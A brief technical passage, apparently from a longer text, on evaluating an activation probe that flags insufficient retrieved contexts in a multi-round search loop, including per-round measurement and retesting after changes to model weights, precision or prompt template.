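In a search loop, these figures should be measured separately for each round. The second check covers only questions that the first one flagged, so it has a different share of insufficient contexts and probably harder cases. Any change to the model's weights, its numerical precision or the prompt template can shift the activations, so the probe should be retested on labelled examples before the changed system goes live.
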